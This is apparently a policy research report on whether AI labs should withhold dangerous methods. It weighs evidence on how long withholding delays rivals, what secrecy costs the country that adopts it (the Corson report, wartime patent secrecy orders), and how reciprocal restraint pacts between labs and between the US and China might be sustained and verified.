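Other people copied the model sooner. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained one of the same size and planned to release it, but he changed his mind. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released theirs in August, so Leahy's decision delayed a public copy by less than two months. For about the last ten weeks that OpenAI withheld its model, people could largely get the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI had already published the method, so the case shows how long withholding weights can work, but not how long withholding a paper can.

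In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied what happened after GPT-3. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, including the design and training settings but not the weights. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta completed the first successful replication of GPT-3 23 months after the paper came out, and let researchers apply for the replica's weights.

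Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either the scaling laws or a model as capable as GPT-3. His 90 per cent confidence range was 1 to 18 months. Estimates of the lead time from withholding research are unusual, and this one rests on his judgement after a set of case studies and exchanges with about 30 experts. It isn't comparable with Gopher's seven months, because it also counts a rival that had rediscovered only the scaling laws.

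OpenAI's most valuable disclosure was that very large language models were useful and that making them larger would predictably improve them. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to act on this. Technical details mattered more to groups with fewer of these resources. Cottier estimates that a lack of open-source code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by two months, but Meta by only two weeks.

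OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine, partly to postpone wide access to such powerful models. Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but did not estimate by how much. He also thinks labs should check more carefully whether they are in a race to publish. A lab that wrongly expects a rival to publish next month may give up a year's lead.

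OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time to think, but it did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model. The online post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. It finds that open models took longer to match GPT-4, more than a year.

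| Model | What OpenAI disclosed at first | Wait for a similar model with available weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Design, data collection and a small version | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | Design and training settings | 23 months, for approved researchers |
| GPT-4 | Very little about how it was built | More than a year |
| o1-preview | The general approach | 4 months |

The wait for a comparable model was longest after GPT-3, whose method was public, and shortest after o1, about which OpenAI disclosed less. This suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. Cottier found that the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3 was the cost of computing power, whereas DeepSeek could train R1, its counterpart to o1, from a model it already had. The field also grew between 2020 and 2024, so we can't tell from these cases how much longer each wait would have been if OpenAI had disclosed less.

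### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

Since an open-weight model is available to attackers as well, the time it takes to match the best closed models is often used as a guide to how long withholding can work. Several measurements are available:

| Measurement | Period | Average or typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
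| AISI's cyber tests | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date when no closed model was significantly better. A statistical near-tie therefore counts as catching up. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag would be six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warns that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Attackers may also pay less. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices,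 a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A lab deciding whether to withhold a method for finding software flaws should therefore pay more attention to the cyber figures than to a general index.

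These figures may be too low, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, another online post, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Closed labs also keep some of their best models to themselves for a time, so a lag measured from Anthropic's April preview of Mythos leaves out the three months between the end of training and that preview.

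How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos 5 depends heavily on the choice of test. Z.ai's claim that it nearly matched Mythos 5 rests on CyberGym, the test of finding flaws, where GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher. But all eight models listed for CyberGym on Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, score between 77.2 and 84.5 per cent, so the test barely separates them. In a timed test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

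When Baptista and Chen reported the claim for Reuters on 14 August, nobody had independently verified the scores. British and American government testers had examined another Chinese model, Kimi K3, the month before. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest models with strong cyber skills. This is a reason to wait for outside tests of GLM-5.3 before concluding that the lag has nearly vanished, though it is not direct evidence about that model.

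### Why a lag between models is not a lead time

Suppose a lab discovers a method in January, withholds it, and releases a closed model that uses it in June. Another developer works out the method in July and releases an equally good open model in October. The lag between the models is four months, but the lead time on the method is six months.

Now suppose the other developer had also discovered the method in January, but could not get enough chips to finish its model before October. The lag would still be four months, but withholding the paper would have gained no time against that developer. Or the developer might have matched the closed model without the method, by using better data or distillation. The US–China gap also compares finished models, so it doesn't measure how much time withholding gains either.

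Labs could measure lead time directly by keeping sealed, dated records of the results they withhold and noting when somebody else publishes the same thing. They would also have to count the results that nobody has rediscovered. Suppose a group of labs withholds 20 results. Others publish eight of them after an average of six months, and the remaining 12 are still secret after an average of eight months. Averaging only the eight gives a lead time of six months. But the 20 results have been secret for a combined 12 years, with eight rediscoveries, which is a rate of two-thirds of a rediscovery per result per year. If that rate is constant, the average lead time is 18 months.

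These records would miss rivals who rediscover a result and keep quiet. That matters little if the goal of withholding is to prevent misuse, as long as the rivals keep the secret well. But if the goal is to keep a rival behind, the records would overstate how long withholding delays that rival. To correct the estimate, someone with confidential access to several labs' records would have to compare them.

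To measure how much withholding slows other people's systems, a lab would also need to know how fast those systems would have appeared after publication. It could choose a set of harmless results, publish a random half immediately and hold the rest for a year. The effect of withholding would be the difference in how long outsiders took to build working systems. Harmless results are an imperfect guide to dangerous ones because attackers may search harder for a method that helps them, but random selection would at least prevent systematic differences in chips, staff and data between the two halves.

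Preventing misuse also requires measuring how quickly defenders turn access into protection. Commey lists this among the quantities nobody has measured. In July 2026, the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to pass flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. The clearinghouse could record how long each repair takes, but the launch announcement gave no repair times.

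## What secrecy costs the country that adopts it

A country that keeps a research result from its rivals also keeps it from most of its own researchers. Supporters of openness argue that secrecy therefore weakens the country more than it weakens a rival, which may still get the result by spying, by distilling the country's models or by discovering it independently.

Suppose a lab withholds a method that would be worth 10 units a year to American universities and companies outside the lab, and the same to a Chinese rival. If the outsiders take two years on average to find a substitute and the rival takes six months, the outsiders lose 20 units and the rival loses 5. The rival would lose more only if the method were worth over four times as much to it each year as to the outsiders. Domestic users without access are more likely to lose more than the rival when the rival has other routes to the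 result and they have none. For example, an American start-up that distilled a lab's model in breach of the lab's terms would be easier to sue than a Chinese company.

The lab that found the method can keep using it, so a government that cares only about its best lab's lead would count the loss to people outside the lab only where the lab relies on their work. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the rival's loss doesn't matter, and the government has to weigh the outsiders' loss against the damage that withholding prevents.

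### How secrecy slows research at home

American scientists made this argument during the Cold War, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to strengthen its military. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the National Academies' study *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

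The panel thought that controls would make it harder for researchers to find out what others had already done, so some would repeat it. If a method took one lab 30 months of researchers' time and four other American labs each spent as long rediscovering it, those four would spend a total of 120 months repeating finished work. Researchers may also choose a worse approach because they don't know about a better one.

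Mistakes last longer when few people can look for them. The National Academies panel wrote that open review exposes logical errors and conclusions that the data do not support. Suppose a lab working in secret develops a method for finding software flaws and tests it on unusually simple programs. The lab might build on the method for a year before noticing that it fails on other programs.

Universities and small firms are the most likely to be cut off, since they have fewer staff to rediscover what they cannot read. The panel was especially concerned about universities, where students learn by taking part in research. It warned that restrictions could put the best researchers and students off the fields that matter most to defence. In computer security, small groups also protect things that large ones overlook. Commey points out that adding independent defenders extends protection to different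 programs, languages and countries, which duplicating one team's work would not do.

The largest loss from secrecy may be the improvements other people would have made to the research if they had seen it. In its main example, the panel credited American superiority in electronics and computers to the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s. That is only one success, and nobody knows how the industry would have grown if the information had spread more slowly.

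Secrecy can also leave a country less able to use what others publish. The panel observed that people rarely learn practical know-how from written accounts and usually need to work in a field for a long time to acquire it. By the same reasoning, students who have never worked with advanced methods will be slower to understand a foreign paper that improves on those methods.

The panel measured none of these effects, but four decades later an economist used patents from the Second World War to measure some of them.

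### Patents that the US government kept secret

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies a July 1940 US law that let the Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. The office withheld the patent while the order was in force. Inventors could offer the invention to the government but could not appeal the order, and from 1941 they risked up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention.

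The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications during the war. In the peak year, they covered more than half of the applications in radar and cryptography. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, except those on nuclear energy.

Gross first compared firms' patenting before and after the war. Firms that had received more secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it afterwards:

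| Firms | Change in the chance of patenting in the field in 1946–50, for every 10 percentage points more of a firm's wartime applications made secret |
|---|---|
| All firms | −2.7 points |
| Firms doing research for the government's wartime research office | +1.2 points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| Other firms | −4.0 points |
| Small firms (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | −6.7 points |
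| Large firms | −2.2 points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

The effect for all firms was almost as large in 1956–60. Firms may have been inventing just as much and keeping their inventions as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. But Gross would then have expected large firms to react more than small ones, so he thinks firms changed their research.

Gross counted how often later patents cited each invention to see whether secrecy slowed other inventors. Officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret, so he could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year.

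He therefore compared the secret patents by filing year. Most of the secrecy orders ended together, so secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years but hardly delayed those filed in 1945. If secrecy holds back later inventions, the 1940 patents should have fewer citations than the 1945 ones, after allowing for differences between ordinary patents from the same years and fields.

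Among firms not working for the wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came from citations by other inventors, while firms cited their own secret inventions about as often as before. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the secret invention and later faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed other people's work without causing the idea to be lost for good.

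Gross found no such effect for firms working for the wartime research office, perhaps partly because they could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted people, such as military suppliers.

Secrecy also seems to have kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but hardly any from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

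The secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents or in books until 1945, when the orders ended.

This is good evidence that secrecy slows research at home, but Gross did not measure what foreign rivals lost, so his study doesn't show that secrecy hurt the United States more than its enemies. The effect on American invention as a whole is also unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests the overall damage may have been limited.

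Besides stopping publication, the wartime orders denied inventors a patent and often prevented them from selling the invention. An AI lab that withholds a paper can still sell a model built with the method, so it has less reason to abandon the field than a small firm had in 1943. The findings about other inventors apply better to AI, since outsiders can't build on a method they can't read, whether a government or a lab withheld it. They may still learn something by using the model, which some wartime inventors could not do with a secret invention.

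### The Corson report and the directive of 1985

The Corson panel accepted that the Soviet Union was getting a great deal of useful American technology, but it thought very little of this came through universities or open scientific communication. The panel saw no documented case in which open communication had directly caused a significant loss of critical technology. Legal purchases of equipment, spying and illegal trade had all done more damage.

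The panel also thought that secrecy limited what the Soviet Union could do with American research. Soviet scientists could understand the papers, but the military was so secretive and compartmentalized that new ideas might not reach the people designing weapons. If so, secrecy was harming the Soviet Union in the way the panel feared it would harm the United States.

The panel recommended a general strategy of "security by accomplishment", meaning that the United States should rely on making faster progress than its rival. It still allowed for some secrecy. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met four conditions:

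- It is developing rapidly, and basic science can soon lead to an application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has controls as secure as the American ones.

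The method for finding software flaws could meet the first three conditions, with China in place of the Soviet Union, but it would fail the fourth if a Chinese lab were about to publish the same method. The panel in effect made the collective action problem part of its test, since it saw no point in restricting research that a rival could get elsewhere.

The panel suggested milder controls for technologies that met all four conditions but did not justify full classification. Authors would send a manuscript to the government when they submitted it to a journal. Officials would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not require them, although the government could still classify research it had paid for.

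In September 1985, the Reagan administration turned much of this advice into policy with NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive says that the results of basic and applied research that scientists would ordinarily publish should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research of this kind at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. Agencies have to consider whether classification is needed before awarding a grant.

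The directive left out the panel's milder controls. Under it, an agency that wants to restrict covered research more than the law already does must either classify the work or leave the researchers free to publish. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved, but it also identified a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum.

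The policy outlasted the Cold War. In November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed that it remained in effect (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*, 2001). The Defense Department later told its agencies the same in a memorandum reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) similarly warns that protecting sensitive technology must not unduly slow innovation.

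NSDD-189 doesn't require private AI labs to publish. It limits the restrictions the government can place on research it funds, and it excludes companies' proprietary research. Its history shows that American governments accepted the case for openness, but not how much openness benefited the country.

### American researchers and Chinese open models

American AI researchers have partly made up for closed American models by using Chinese ones. Two students who took CS 224R, a popular Stanford course on reinforcement learning, wrote in The Stanford Review that it allowed only Qwen models, from China's Alibaba, for final projects. They reported that other notable Stanford courses also used Qwen, and explained that Chinese open models often offered a better balance of cost and performance than American ones.

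Such projects need weights because students have to change how a model behaves and observe the effect. A closed model's API usually allows much less of this. But a course may choose a model because it is small, cheap or familiar, so the example doesn't show that American research would stop without Qwen.

CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported in August that the most popular open-weight models came from China, but gave no download figures. Even download counts would be an imperfect measure of dependence on Chinese models, because one university may download a model hundreds of times while another shares a single copy across a department. A better measure would be the number of American research projects that used a Chinese model and could not have used an American open model instead.

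Chinese openness means that American secrecy does less harm at home. The student in the earlier example can download Qwen instead of waiting two years for a substitute. But this makes American researchers dependent on decisions made in China. If Alibaba kept more of its models closed, or Beijing restricted exports of weights, they would lose part of that substitute, while rivals in China could still use their own models.

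These examples concern weights, and a Chinese model is not always a substitute for an American paper. Someone studying how a model works can use Qwen, and would also benefit from the release of an open American model. But someone trying to repeat an unpublished American experiment needs the lab to publish its method.

### American policy on open models

The Trump administration has supported open models partly for the sake of American researchers. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called open models essential for academic research, because rigorous experiments often require access to a model's weights and training data. It also argued that businesses and governments can use open models without sending sensitive data to an outside company. It called for the United States to have leading open models, which could become standards around the world.

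Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared, but the plan supported open models anyway. Under the plan's argument about standards, wide foreign use is an advantage, whereas people who favor withholding research from a rival see it as a danger.

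Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* reports that in July 2026 an unnamed senior official left open the possibility of executive action on open models because of concerns about China. In the same briefing, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration needed to secure and strengthen the American open-source industry.

On 4 August, the White House told American companies that open-weight models would be exempt from its new voluntary programme of government testing, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Some officials had considered restricting open models, and people across the technology industry objected. Amodei had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

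Later that month, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI is not on it. But the list includes AI in general, so the omission is only weak evidence that the administration had changed its mind. The changes of summer 2026 mostly concerned how to handle the risks of open models and did not reverse the plan's support for them.

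### What narrow restraint would cost

A large lab avoids many of the costs of its own secrecy because its researchers can check each other's work and improve each other's methods. Gross's results support this, since firms kept building on their own secret inventions and large firms were less likely than small ones to leave a field. He adds that secrecy may even benefit some established firms by holding back their competitors. The country can still lose what outsiders would have invented, and this may eventually hurt large labs too, because they hire from universities.

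Openness also helps rivals, who read the same papers. In 1982 the Corson panel found that open science leaked little of importance, partly because it expected the Soviet military to be slow to use new science. That expectation does not fit China today. A Chinese AI lab can try a published method within weeks if it has the computing power, and other Chinese labs can adopt it soon afterwards.

The strongest reply to the claim is that a lab can withhold a few dangerous results and publish the rest. Suppose withholding the method for finding software flaws costs American outsiders $2 million a month, or $12 million over six months. In the earlier example, withholding it prevents $60 million of damage. If the lab also withheld 100 harmless papers of the same value, outsiders would lose another $1.2 billion without making anyone safer from attack.

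A secrecy policy can be narrow, as the government's peacetime use of secrecy orders shows. Between 2005 and 2015, the Patent Office received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 new secrecy orders, or about one for every 5,000 applications. Even if each secret invention were ten times as valuable as an average one, the orders would have covered only about 0.2 per cent of the inventions' total value.

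A policy that covers a small share of all research can still cover much of one field. The wartime orders affected only 4 per cent of applications overall, but at their peak they covered most of those in radar. A rule against publishing dangerous work on software flaws might likewise have little effect on AI research in general but a large effect on computer security. If researchers expected to be unable to publish, some would choose another subject, and defenders would lose their help. Gross's finding about small firms suggests this could happen, though those firms also lost the right to sell their inventions.

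Gross's comparison of long and short secrecy is the most relevant evidence on how narrow restraint harms the country that adopts it, because it concerns selected inventions. It suggests that a few months of secrecy hindered other inventors less than several years did. The Corson panel's arguments mostly concern broad controls, and the panel accepted narrow ones. American students' use of Qwen is the least relevant evidence, because American companies keep whole models closed for commercial reasons as well as to prevent misuse. A university that wants an open model for teaching would gain little if labs published the few methods they consider dangerous.

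## Reciprocity when publishing is visible and withholding is not

A lab may accept the drawbacks of withholding a dangerous method if its rivals withhold it too. It will find out quickly if one of them publishes, because the whole field can read the paper. It can't tell so easily what a silent rival is doing. The rival may be withholding the method out of caution or to protect a product, or it may not have found the method at all. It may also be using the method to get ahead.

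How much this matters depends on what the labs have agreed. If they have agreed only to keep the method from attackers, a rival that uses it privately hasn't broken the agreement, and the labs can see the breach they fear most, which is publication. If they have also agreed not to use the method, or not to pass it to customers and partners, a rival can break the agreement without anyone noticing.

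A lab also gains little trust by staying silent. Suppose a lab thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, where a careful rival withholds every dangerous result and a careless one publishes each one it finds. The rival has a 20 per cent chance of finding such a result in any year. If it publishes one, the lab knows it is careless. If it stays silent for a year, the probability that it is careful rises only from 50 to 56 per cent, because a careless rival would probably have had nothing to publish either. In the stag hunt described earlier, a lab had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would withhold before doing so itself, which would take four silent years in this example.

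Commercial secrecy makes silence even harder to interpret. If careless rivals kept half of their dangerous results to themselves for business reasons, five years of silence would raise the probability that a particular rival is careful to only 63 per cent, instead of 75. The lab would still benefit from the rival's silence, but that silence might end when its business interests changed, as Meta's partial return to open weights suggests.

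A sudden stop in publishing is easier to notice, as when Flerov guessed from missing papers that a bomb programme existed. But it suggests that a rival is hiding something, which is more likely to cause alarm than trust.

### How repeated dealings can sustain restraint

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab gets 4 if both labs withhold, 2 if both publish and 5 if it publishes alone. If the labs play once, both publish. But labs keep making discoveries, so suppose that in each round each lab has a new dangerous result and decides whether to publish it. Each practises conditional restraint, withholding as long as the other does. If one publishes, both publish everything from the next round on.

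Let δ be the weight a lab gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. By publishing alone, the lab gains 5 − 4 = 1 immediately. It then loses 4 − 2 = 2 in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Withholding is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3

A lab therefore doesn't have to be very patient if its rival notices a breach immediately. If the lab breaches privately, for example by giving the method to a favoured customer, it may keep collecting 5 until the rival finds out. If that takes k rounds, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

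| Rounds before the rival notices | Weight a lab must give to the next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.87 |

Publishing a paper belongs in the first row, and private transfers belong further down. If labs make such discoveries every three months, a four-round delay keeps a breach hidden for a year.

The weight labs give to future payoffs also has to reflect the chance that the race will end. Suppose that, if there is a next round, labs value a payoff in it at 95 per cent of one now. With immediate detection, they can sustain restraint if they expect the race to last about one and a half rounds on average. With a four-round delay, they have to expect it to last five rounds, or 15 months. A lab that thought one company was about to win the race for good would have little reason to keep a pact if breaches took a year to discover.

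Reciprocity breaks down if both labs know which round is last. Neither has future cooperation to protect in that round, so both publish. Since they will publish then regardless, they have nothing to lose by publishing in the round before, and so on back to the first. The labs avoid this problem if they don't know when the last round will be. They also avoid it in a stag hunt, where a lab withholds even in the last round if it trusts its rival to do the same.

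Mistaken accusations also weaken restraint. Labs can usually tell whether a paper exists, but they can be wrong about who is responsible for it. If an academic group publishes the method, each lab may suspect the other of leaking it. Labs may also disagree about whether a paper on a related technique gives the method away.

If such a mistake ends the pact with probability ε in each round, the required weight rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ε). When ε is 10 per cent, the required weight rises from 0.33 to 0.37 with immediate detection, and from 0.76 to 0.84 with a four-round delay. When ε is 25 per cent, no weight is high enough to sustain restraint with a four-round delay, because the pact would probably collapse soon anyway and a lab loses little by breaking it first.

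Labs can limit the damage by forgiving each other. For example, both could publish for one round after an accusation and then go back to withholding. Because this punishment is milder, labs need a weight of 0.5 with immediate detection, or 0.59 if one round in ten brings a mistaken accusation. But at that error rate they withhold in about 91 per cent of rounds, whereas a pact with permanent punishment would break down after ten rounds on average.

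If a lab punishes a rival for publishing by releasing more dangerous methods itself, much of the harm falls on outsiders. A lab that cares about those outsiders may be unwilling to retaliate, and a rival that knows this has less to fear. Refusing to warn the rival about newly discovered flaws would harm fewer outsiders, though the rival's customers might still suffer.

### What happens when rivals know each other's strength

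Labs could detect private breaches sooner if they saw more of each other's work, but they would also learn how close the race is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how this knowledge affects the risks that states take with a dangerous new military technology. They find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they discover they are close.

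An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the model to AI. Two rivals differ in capability, and each gives up one unit of performance for every unit of safety. The winner's safety, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its technology works without a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, is the share of a safe victory's value that a rival loses if the other side wins.

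In the most decisive kind of race, the better performer always wins, however small its advantage. If enmity is 0.9 and both sides know each other's capability, the draft's formulas give:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.45 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 0% |

Now suppose each side's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The average chance of disaster is 38 per cent if both sides know both capabilities, and 30 per cent if each knows only its own. If neither side knows either capability, the chance is zero, because cutting corners is then not worth the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had also found that information can make a race more dangerous.

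The result can reverse when luck plays a larger part in deciding who wins. A rival that knows it is well behind gains little by cutting corners, and the leader knows it has room to be careful. If each side knows only its own capability, neither can be sure of its position, so both keep taking risks. In the draft's main example, public information is more dangerous only if the measure of decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a side with a performance advantage of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time, and a side with an advantage of 0.5 wins 95 per cent.

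The draft also finds that the risk grows if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. The loser is usually the side that was behind and took more risks. Each side is also tempted to rely on the other to be careful.

Both versions are about safety in development, and each side chooses only once, so neither tests whether reciprocity works. They do suggest that labs should be careful about how they prove they are withholding research. If a single discovery could decide the race, telling a close competitor about it could make both labs less careful. Proof that a lab is withholding something should therefore reveal as little as possible about how far ahead the lab is.

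Role-playing games give some idea of how people behave when they can't observe their rivals. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players took the parts of the American and Chinese governments and of technology companies racing to build very advanced AI. Secrecy often failed, since theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events.

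Players also used secrecy to break promises. Even after they agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Those playing companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, for example by taking over the companies.

This evidence comes from what three people who ran the games recalled to an expert interviewer. It doesn't include a count of broken agreements, and players may deceive more readily in a game than officials would in a real negotiation. It still fits the repeated game, since players can break promises about internal work for several rounds before anyone notices.

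### Conditional commitments that AI companies have made

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety policies that depend partly on what their competitors do. The policies cover how the companies develop and deploy models, but they do not commit the companies to withholding papers.

- Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.
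- OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

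OpenAI's condition is the easiest for outsiders to check because a competitor's release is public, although people may disagree about its safeguards. Google's depends on what other companies adopt, and a company can adopt a policy without following it. Anthropic's depends on its lead, which is hard to measure while companies keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic could overestimate its lead if a competitor hid its progress, or think its lead was too small to pause if a competitor exaggerated its progress.

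These conditions protect a company from being the only careful one. To encourage rivals to be careful as well, a commitment also has to tell them what they will get in return. For publication, it might read: "We will withhold any method that doubles a model's success rate at exploiting software flaws on an agreed test. We will do so for twelve months, as long as the following four companies do the same." The companies would also have to settle several questions:

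- **Who decides whether a paper breaks the promise?** An outsider's discovery makes it pointless to keep that method secret, but it is not a breach by any member.
- **What happens after a breach?** If a member publishes one method, the others could publish that method and still withhold the rest.
- **How long do they wait before responding?** Thirty days would give the accused company time to explain and would add little to the delay if discoveries come every few months.
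- **What may members share privately?** They would probably want an exception for warning the people who can repair the flaws, and a ban on giving the method to customers.

Nobody can withdraw a method once it is published, so a commitment about publication should require stronger evidence before anyone retaliates than a company needs before relaxing its safeguards.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

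A pact that included Chinese labs would probably need Beijing's approval, and the US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. They held their first dialogue on it during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents.

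The two official accounts of the talks differ slightly. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence and said the next round would be in November. Neither account mentioned withholding research.

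On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

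Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Trump said they both thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. When reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

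The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the countries would not affect this. But he also said that American labs had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

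Like an agreement to withhold research, the military agreement is hard for either country to verify. An observer who sees a missile launched can't tell whether a person approved the launch. The governments have been willing to discuss AI risks while they compete, but the talks don't show that either would let the other check what its labs are doing.

The incident channel could still make mistaken accusations about publication less likely. If a dangerous method appeared online, the American government could ask whether a Chinese lab had released it deliberately, and China could explain that an outsider had published it. But unless the governments agree on which incidents they must report, silence on the channel might mean either that nothing has happened or that one side has decided not to report an incident.

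### Ways to prove that a lab is withholding a result

A lab can prove that it had a result on a certain date without revealing the result yet, by using a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters. With a good modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a different document that produces the same string. The lab writes up its method, adds a long random number, and publishes the resulting string. If it later reveals the document and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match.

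Without the random number, a rival that had narrowed a short document down to a thousand possibilities could hash all of them and see which one matched. The date also has to be reliable, so the lab should publish the hash somewhere it can't alter the record, such as a newspaper.

Suppose a lab publishes a cryptographic commitment to a method in January 2027 and another group publishes the same method in January 2029. The lab can then open its commitment and prove that it had the method for two years without publishing it. This gives its researchers a claim to the discovery and the lab a record of restraint. Joliot, Halban and Kowarski did something similar in October 1939, when they left a sealed note on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences, which opened it after the war.

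However, the lab gets this credit only after it opens the commitment. Until then, rivals can't tell whether the string stands for a major discovery or a blank page. A dishonest lab could also commit to a hundred guesses and open only the one that turned out to be right. Rivals could insist that it eventually open all of them, but revealing methods that are still secret would be unsafe.

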